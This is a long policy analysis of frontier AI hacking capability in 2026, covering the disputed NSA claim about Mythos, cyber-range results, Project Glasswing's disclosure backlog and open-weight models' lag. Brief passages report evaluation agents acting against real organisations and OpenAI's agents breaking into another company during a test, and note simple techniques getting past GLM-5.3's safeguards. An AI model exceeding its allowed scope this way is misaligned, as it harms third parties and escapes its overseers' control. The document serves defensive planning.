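On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

The remark was second-hand. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), the official notice of the hearing, lists four witnesses from an industry association and policy institutes, but not Rudd. Warner was also arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The quotation then appeared in *The Economist*, and social media users turned it into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said that it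 would be a mistake to take the words literally, and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

A better source is the US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press later in June. The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a test together, and that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* reports that the official added that this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

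An official has confirmed an authorised test and some quick discoveries, but nobody has confirmed on the record that Mythos broke into anything or that "almost all" classified systems were vulnerable. The public accounts also leave out where in the network the testers started, how much they helped the model, and whether the flaws were new to the NSA. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reported that officials praised the model's speed but would not say what it had found.

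Warner's version could be true. AISI had seen the model take over a weakly defended network from the inside, and a classified network that relies on its isolation may be less secure inside than its owners think. But the AP account supports a more modest claim, and the two versions differ along the line Epoch drew between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Government planners should use the AP version unless the NSA publishes more.

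### The newest models

Graham predicted in the spring that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. AISI's results bore this out less than eight months later.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average | None | – |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None | – |
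| Mythos Preview, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a harder test than The Last Ones. It has stronger security controls, and AISI did not lay out a chain of weaknesses for the model to follow, as it had in The Last Ones. The Zero Energy results in the table come from AISI's report of 1 December, which covered only OpenAI's models, so they do not show how those models compare with competitors' models.

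In August, after a few days of internal tests on the model that became GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety policy. It told the public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At launch, it confirmed that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

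Irregular was more cautious. It agreed that the model could endanger real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, since many "well-protected" systems are not "fully hardened", and most organisations probably don't meet even the lower standard.

Benchmark scores can also depend on the age of the flaws tested. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but only 39% on a newer set of recent ones, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI built the newer set because a model's training data may include descriptions of older flaws, so the lower score is a better guide to how the model would handle a newly disclosed one.

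The improvement from Mythos Preview to Claude Mythos 5 was smaller. In June, Mythos 5 finished 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios written by Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview. On 8 December, the AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security, and that neither completed the institute's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, however, and is not Anthropic's most capable model.

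Testing on this scale has itself become risky. In August the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents with internet access had acted against real people and organisations during a cyber evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October. Britain's main source of independent evidence was therefore working at reduced capacity for part of the time that OpenAI was preparing its most capable hacking model yet.

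### What a government could have known before April 2026

| Date | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| It begins | Some time before 7 April 2026, when the model first has the capability |
| The developer or victim finds out | Before 7 April, in Anthropic's own tests |
| A government learns of it | AISI tests an early version before deployment; its report gives no test dates |
| The government acts | AISI publishes its results in April; Australia issues guidance on 9 April |
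| Protection is in place | Anthropic limits access from 7 April, but repairs to the flaws continue for months |

The timeline starts late because it follows one model, but the trend behind it had been visible for longer. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The British government promoted the findings in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, where the Prime Minister's AI adviser, Jade Leung, called them the most robust public evidence from any government body on the speed of AI progress.

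AISI measures progress in hacking by a model's time horizon. It estimates how long an expert would need for each of its short tasks, then works out the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. That estimate became public only in May, but AISI, a government institute, had it two months before Anthropic's announcement.

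The method has weak points. Experts estimated how long most of the tasks would take, without timing anyone doing them. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could no longer measure how far ahead it was. AISI also limited models to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the allowance on the ranges, to keep results comparable over the years. This limit understates what the newest models can do. However, the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and data from the evaluator METR implied a similar pace for software work in general.

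More specific warnings followed in the weeks before the announcement. By 23 March AISI had published tests of seven models on its two ranges. It had also published a separate study with Irregular, which found that tests with small token budgets understated what recent models could do. Opus 4.6, already on sale to the public, was getting halfway through The Last Ones. An official who read these results together could have expected some model to finish that range fairly soon, and could have started the slow work of patching and staffing without knowing which company would build the model.

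The date was much harder to predict. AISI warned that its curve was not a forecast, and Mythos Preview exceeded both of AISI's trend lines. Epoch estimated that a planner who extended the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting flaws in about November 2026, with a plausible range from July 2026 to May 2027. That planner would have prepared for the right danger but would probably have had seven months of work left when Mythos Preview arrived.

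## Project Glasswing: fixing software before attackers have the same model

With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use Mythos Preview to repair important software before attackers had an equally capable model. The head start helps only if the repairs are installed on the computers that run the software before it ends.

### Who got the model

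The programme began on 7 April with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). They could search their own code and open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic expected them to share what they learned where they could, and promised to publish a report within 90 days.

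Once the $100 million in free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. A run as long as AISI's 100-million-token attempts would cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Vetted defenders can now use the newer Mythos 5.2 at about a third of those prices, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Open-source security organisations also received $4 million in donations. Usage credits can cover a model's work finding flaws and drafting repairs, but not the time volunteers spend checking the drafts.

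The main US cyber defence agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), was not on the list. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos, although Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. The NSA was using Mythos, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Treasury was still negotiating for access. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff and might have struggled to use the model anyway, but power plant operators and banks often ask it what to fix first.

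European institutions waited longer for access. Finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU states demanded it after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments relied on. No European institution could see those findings, according to The Next Web. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the programme.

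A day later Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The company acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first group had included few from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Those sectors, which find patching hardest, mostly started eight weeks after the technology companies.

ENISA later received Mythos 5, but neither it nor Britain's AISI had the newer Mythos 5.1, Techzine reported, citing a European Commission spokesperson and an insider. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme, with three levels of access, that security teams can apply to join. Anthropic had reason to start small, since it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. But for the first two months, a private company largely decided which governments could use its best model to check their own systems.

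### What the searches found

The partners quickly found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

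More is public about Anthropic's own search of open-source software. One flaw it found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had been in the video program FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of this work. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of its first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list, so they can be compared with later ones.

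| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws, before anyone checks them | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patches installed by users | No count | No count |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, as real. This rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The firms prioritized the most serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 they had not checked. The models were less reliable at rating severity. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but judged only 1,094 to be high or critical.

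The count tracks flaws only until a maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that a release does not mean users have installed it. One flaw, in the cryptography library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website and run a convincing fake. The maintainers have fixed it, but billions of devices use wolfSSL, and each stays exposed until its manufacturer or owner installs the new version.

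Some security specialists think the programme has achieved little. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to having to take the company's word for it. Anthropic keeps the details of most flaws secret so that attackers cannot use them, usually for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that the record has not been altered. This answers part of the objection, but a hash does not show whether a flaw is important.

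The most detailed criticism is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security vendor VulnCheck. By 9 November the firm had traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two. It also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings and compared them with the 37,966 suspected flaws. The dashboard lists 629 fixes for the same date, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

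That comparison is too harsh, because nobody had yet told maintainers about most of the 37,966. Of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported, 12% had a patch, which is a fairer figure but still low. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings, which weakens VulnCheck's claim that a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670 in two months, was a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. The count of two known attacks is hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers or that defenders fixed the useful ones in time.

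### Why repairs fall behind

Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week to open-source maintainers, who patched about 23 a week. The number of reported flaws with no known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

A reviewer first has to reproduce each finding, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report. Anthropic pays six outside firms to do this, and describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Many findings the firms have confirmed have not yet gone to a maintainer.

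Anthropic has therefore sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because maintainers asked for them. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers. By VulnCheck's count, the curl project's maintainers had decided that 19 of the 34 reports they received through Anthropic's open-source scanning service were not vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Curl is only one project, and a heavily searched one, but its results suggest that the 94.2% rate is a poor guide to unchecked reports.

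Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports before Glasswing began. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average is probably too low, because maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and it leaves out the slower repairs that were still unfinished.

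Companies that repair their own code move faster. In three weeks, business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to ownership, since a company can order its own engineers to fix its code, though these flaws may also have been easier to fix.

In August Anthropic put $35 million into a fund for open-source security. The grants cover urgent patches, tools that automate patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack (The Next Web, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that the money is again in Claude credits. The credits will help most where writing patches is the slow part, and least where a project has nobody to review the patches.

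After the maintainer finishes a patch, users still have to test and install it. Verizon found that this took a median of 43 days, while Mythos needed only hours to turn patches into exploits. Some old equipment has no supported update. Anthropic's security researchers attribute a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

### How much a head start is worth

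The number of known flaws still open when attackers get an equally good model depends on the length of the head start and the speed of repair. If defenders know of N flaws and fix p of them each week, and attackers get such a model after T weeks, max(0, N − pT) of those flaws are still open on that day. The figures below are illustrative and assume 1,000 flaws.

| Fixed per week (p) | Open after 10 weeks | Open after 20 weeks | Open after 40 weeks |
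|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 800 | 600 |
| 20 | 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 40 | 600 | 200 | 0 |
| 80 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula multiplies p by T, doubling either has the same effect. Fixing 20 flaws a week for 20 weeks leaves 600 open, and doubling the speed or the time reduces that to 200. But the benefit of extra time depends on how fast defenders work. In ten more weeks, they fix 100 flaws at the slowest speed in the table and 400 at a speed of 40 a week.

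In practice defenders have more to gain from p. The length of the head start depends largely on rival developers, some of them in other countries. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. On 8 December, 35 weeks after Glasswing began, AISI reported that an open-weight model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's cyber ranges. If that model is also as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws in code, the head start has already ended.

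Extra time would do little to clear the open-source backlog at the present speed. In November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known patch. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to fix them all. In an extra 26 weeks they would fix about 600, and they would have to work more than seven times as fast to finish in that time.

The formula also treats a flaw as closed once a patch exists. If users take six weeks to install each patch, close to Verizon's median, a typical machine still lacks the last six weeks of patches when the attackers catch up. With 40 fixes a week and a 20-week head start, 440 of the 1,000 flaws are still open on that machine, compared with 200 in the table.

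Real flaws also differ in importance, so a team that fixes the worst ones first may be fairly safe with 200 unfixed. But N grows whenever someone runs a better model over the same code, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

### Searching government code

Unlike Anthropic, the British government could order repairs to the code it was searching. For its first pilot, teams from nine public bodies met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search code that the government had already published. They found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per weakness before staff time, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

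One of the weaknesses was in an automated process that prepared software for an important public service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run part of the comment as a command. An attacker could have used this to steal the passwords and keys available to the process, and perhaps alter the service's code.

The teams got the best results by giving models narrow tasks in a fixed sequence. One team used six stages, in which each AI agent challenged the previous agent's findings. A person then checked every line of the result. With a good setup like this, many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well. This weakens the argument that access to one particular model is decisive, at least for finding flaws.

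By 1 December the government's searches had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, according to iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) and The i Paper's *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026). This count does not show how many flaws remain open. The UK Government had concluded from the first pilot that "finding isn't the same as fixing", because every repair still had to go through the departments' ordinary review.

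| Date | Open-source flaws that Anthropic found | First British pilot |
|---|---|---|
| It begins | A project releases the faulty code, in one case 27 years earlier | A department publishes the faulty code |
| The developer or victim finds out | The maintainer receives a report, sometimes long after the model finds the flaw | During the month-long search |
| A government learns of it | Anthropic briefs some US agencies by April; EU institutions are still asking for access in May | At once, because government teams do the searching |
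| The government acts | Maintainers, rather than governments, make the repairs | Departments rank the findings and fix the exploitable ones |
| Protection is in place | 629 of 5,087 reported flaws have a patch by 2 November, with no count of installations | The departments have fixed all critical weaknesses; no total is public for the others |

The pilot went faster largely because one organisation found the flaws, owned the code and could decide to fix it. A government can't make that decision for an unpaid maintainer abroad whose software library its hospitals use.

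### Calls for a larger effort

On 27 August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They said there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The signatories listed on the letter's page, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, are mostly technology, security and financial companies, with a few telecoms and consulting firms but no hospitals or water companies. Many of them sell AI or security products and would profit from a surge in spending on defence, though they also see more attacks than almost anyone else.

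OpenAI published more specific demands on 21 October in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The paper described a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wanted governments to give defenders advanced AI and help modernise their systems. It also wanted governments to impose security requirements on the companies that develop frontier models, the services that host them, and the organisations and people that use them.

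This goes further than Glasswing, which relied on voluntary work. OpenAI also named old problems that better models alone do not solve, including weak access controls and a lack of money for maintenance and recovery. OpenAI had its own failure in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

A government could raise p in ways that credits cannot, by requiring manufacturers to support their devices for longer or paying hospitals to replace them. But legislation, procurement and installation take time, whereas the British government's pilot found 407 weaknesses in a month.

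### Whether defenders win in the end

The NCSC, led by Richard Horne, expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, saw a chance in June for security teams to get ahead of attackers. The newest models were then finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months" to discover.

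The best reason to expect this is that a software maker can search a program for flaws before releasing it, while an attacker usually has to wait for the release. A flaw removed before release never needs a patch. Models can also help rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, like the one in the hospital's X-ray server. Anthropic hopes such work will give defenders a permanent advantage.

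One search may not secure a program permanently, because software keeps changing and, as the Firefox results suggest, a newer model may find flaws that an earlier one missed. Software makers would have to repeat the search with each new generation of models, and get access before attackers do. Large companies can probably manage this, but many small suppliers and volunteer projects will need help.

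Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents is compatible with his agency's long-run optimism, because the rise would come during the transition. Anthropic also expects software to become much safer eventually, but sees new risks while people find flaws faster than they patch them. Hospitals and water companies have to get through that period with the equipment they already own.

A successful repair programme can make the transition worse for organisations that cannot patch, because attackers can use each published fix to find the flaw. Keeping the flaw secret would not solve this, because attackers with a good enough model could find it themselves. The people who publish patches therefore need to plan for the machines that will never receive them.

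Some defences work without a patch. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint post by the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute, describes three uses of AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response. The last two can protect a machine whose software nobody can change. Anthropic also recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login and thorough logs, because none of these depends on a particular patch arriving in time. For the hospital's X-ray server, this would mean blocking access from the internet, limiting which staff accounts can reach it, and having someone on duty at night with the authority to disconnect it. A hospital can do all of this without a frontier model, but it needs staff and money, which credits for Claude don't provide.

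## Open-weight models: capabilities that cannot be recalled

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because nobody else had a copy. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that choice by publishing the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model. The head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders therefore lasts only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

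### Why nobody can switch off a downloaded model

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls. A government with the legal power can order the company to stop running the model, and every user loses access. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), the US government did this in June 2026, when it banned worldwide access to Mythos, and lifted the ban at the end of the month.

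Once people have downloaded a model, no company can cut off their access to it. A government could order websites to delete the weights and cloud providers to refuse to run them, but copies on private computers and in other countries would still work.

Hardware limits who can use the largest models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, describes its Kimi K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, those would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But criminals can rent servers, and smaller models later match larger ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year.

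Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban users and repair a safeguard that fails. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, points out that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are released. The main remaining safeguard is the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but this is part of the weights, which users can change.

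Some open models hardly refuse in the first place. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI met no refusals when it had GLM-5.3 build attacks on a browser.

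### How far behind open models are

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability. The estimate depends on GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, which matched the score of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The index combines many benchmarks, because few models have taken all the same tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which added 34 cyber benchmarks to a general index of AI capability. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

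predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch chooses the value of C that brings the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the same level.

Epoch measures uncertainty by refitting the index 2,000 times on resampled results and reporting the range of the middle 90% of estimates. Converting a score into months adds more uncertainty, because leading models appear at irregular intervals and a small change in score can match an open model to a different closed one. Epoch's estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend had a much wider interval, so a range of six to seven months looks too precise for planning.

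In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, on which the open model GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI based the upper figure on cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. It gave the cyber ranges less weight because it had fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model that stalled there lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

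Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and writer, estimated a much shorter lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The estimate is based on scores from Artificial Analysis, a testing company whose main index covers general ability.

Much of the difference comes from what the tests measure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open model with the earliest closed model to reach the same Artificial Analysis score, and puts GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind. On AISI's cyber tests, the same model was four to seven months behind. Epoch AI's general index gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, so cyber capability seems to spread more slowly than general ability.

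Public benchmarks may also overstate open models' capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The two headline estimates also compare open models with different sets of closed models. Raschka used only publicly available ones, while Epoch's cyber index includes restricted ones such as Mythos Preview. Raschka's estimate also came seven weeks later, after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

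The cyber estimates are more relevant to a government planning its cyber defences, and it should plan for the short end of their range. Preparing too late would leave hospitals exposed, while preparing too early would mean doing some work sooner than necessary.

### What fits into seven months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by six to seven months, which is Epoch's figure, one of similar ability would arrive between 7 October and 7 November. Raschka's figure of three months would put the date at 7 July, and AISI's range of four to seven months would put it between 7 August and 7 November.

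In six to seven months, an organisation could complete four consecutive rounds of patching at Verizon's median of 43 days per patch. It could also take forgotten servers off the internet, require a second proof of identity at login and rehearse a night-time shutdown. The British government's first search of its own code took only a month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for companies such as Mozilla, which control their own software.

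A hospital could not replace all its old scanners in that time, and volunteer maintainers could not clear their backlog of flaws. New laws are also slow to pass, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026. Most of the power, water and healthcare organisations in Glasswing joined only in June, which left them 18 to 23 weeks.

The calculation applies an average lag to an unusual model, and UK AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat a jump like Mythos Preview's. Open models did repeat it, at roughly the expected time.

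### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

In July, Kimi K3 still performed worse than the most capable models on tests of cyber-attack skills. In a joint preliminary assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the early version of Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of a target on any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main body for testing AI models.

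GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", though *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), a news report, describes GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview rather than level with it. In Irregular's trials, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

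The most concrete evidence comes from Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built attacks that worked against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who merely opened the attacker's web page could lose files and saved passwords. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

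The price understates how hard this was. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including a realistic test environment. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. The researchers spent roughly another $100,000 on computing to attack Google's Chrome browser, without success. Ament and colleagues did not take this as good evidence that Chrome was safe from better models or better instructions.

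Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life, one of AISI's three new ranges, in 3 of 10 attempts, while Claude Mythos 5 did so in 2. With so few attempts, that counts as a tie. The simulated company had antivirus software on every machine and had disabled weaker login methods. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful run cost about $42. AISI had to switch off the safeguards on Mythos 5, but it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and the model refused nothing.

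Mythos 5 is a somewhat stronger successor to Mythos Preview, so an open model has very probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking simulated networks. GLM-5.3 was already close to it at building exploits. It is less clear whether any open model is as good at finding new flaws in code that has already been searched thoroughly.

### The adaptation period

Researchers had described this interval before Mythos existed. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that developers with the most computing power tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and that society has some time to prepare before more efficient training lets others reach the same level. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argued that permanently stopping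 the spread would require ever more intrusive controls, and that governments should use the buffer to build defences.

Cheaper training shortens the buffer. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributed every improvement to post-training, the later stage that shapes a model for particular tasks. A developer that can make such gains without training a new base model can catch up sooner and for less money.

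Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, saves a developer from discovering everything itself. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not answer a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The suspicion is unproven. Distillation may also have limits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did badly at exploits. Developers can make distillation harder by limiting who may query a model, but then fewer defenders can use it.

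Theft could end the buffer at once. Someone who copies the weights of a closed model has its full capability, without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. None of the lag estimates allows for this. If the thief kept quiet, defenders would still believe they had months left.

### Testing, restricting and hardening

Governments can test an open model before its developer publishes the weights if the developer offers a hosted version first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July. That was fast for a government, but it left four days to act on the findings, and neither government could have ordered a Chinese company to wait.

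Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but chose to hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's assessment that the model was the most cyber-capable open one came about three weeks after the weights were due.

| Date | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| It begins | By 14 August 2026, when Z.ai announces the model |
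| The developer or victim finds out | Before 14 August, in Z.ai's own tests |
| A government learns of it | By 14 August, from the public announcement |
| The government acts | CAISI publishes its assessment on 17 September |
| Protection is in place | No limit on access can hold; Mozilla fixes one of the flaws used against Firefox on 27 October |

Testing would be more useful if officials had agreed beforehand what result should delay a release. They would have to judge each model as if it had no safeguards, because users can remove them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that few capable open models could pass such a test. They want CAISI to develop standards for open models now, so that a frightened government has options other than a ban.

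A ban on releasing dangerous weights would work best if imposed before the first copy is out, and even delaying a release by a few months could help hospitals. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open models with near-frontier cyber skills, though OpenAI sells closed models. But a ban in one country does not bind developers in another, so if the United States stopped only its own companies from publishing weights, attackers could still download Chinese models. If it also banned the use of those models, it would take them away from law-abiding security teams but not from criminals.

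In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users, so organisations had to prepare. This is persuasive for capabilities already in open models, but it does not settle what to do about the next capability, which may still be on one company's servers.

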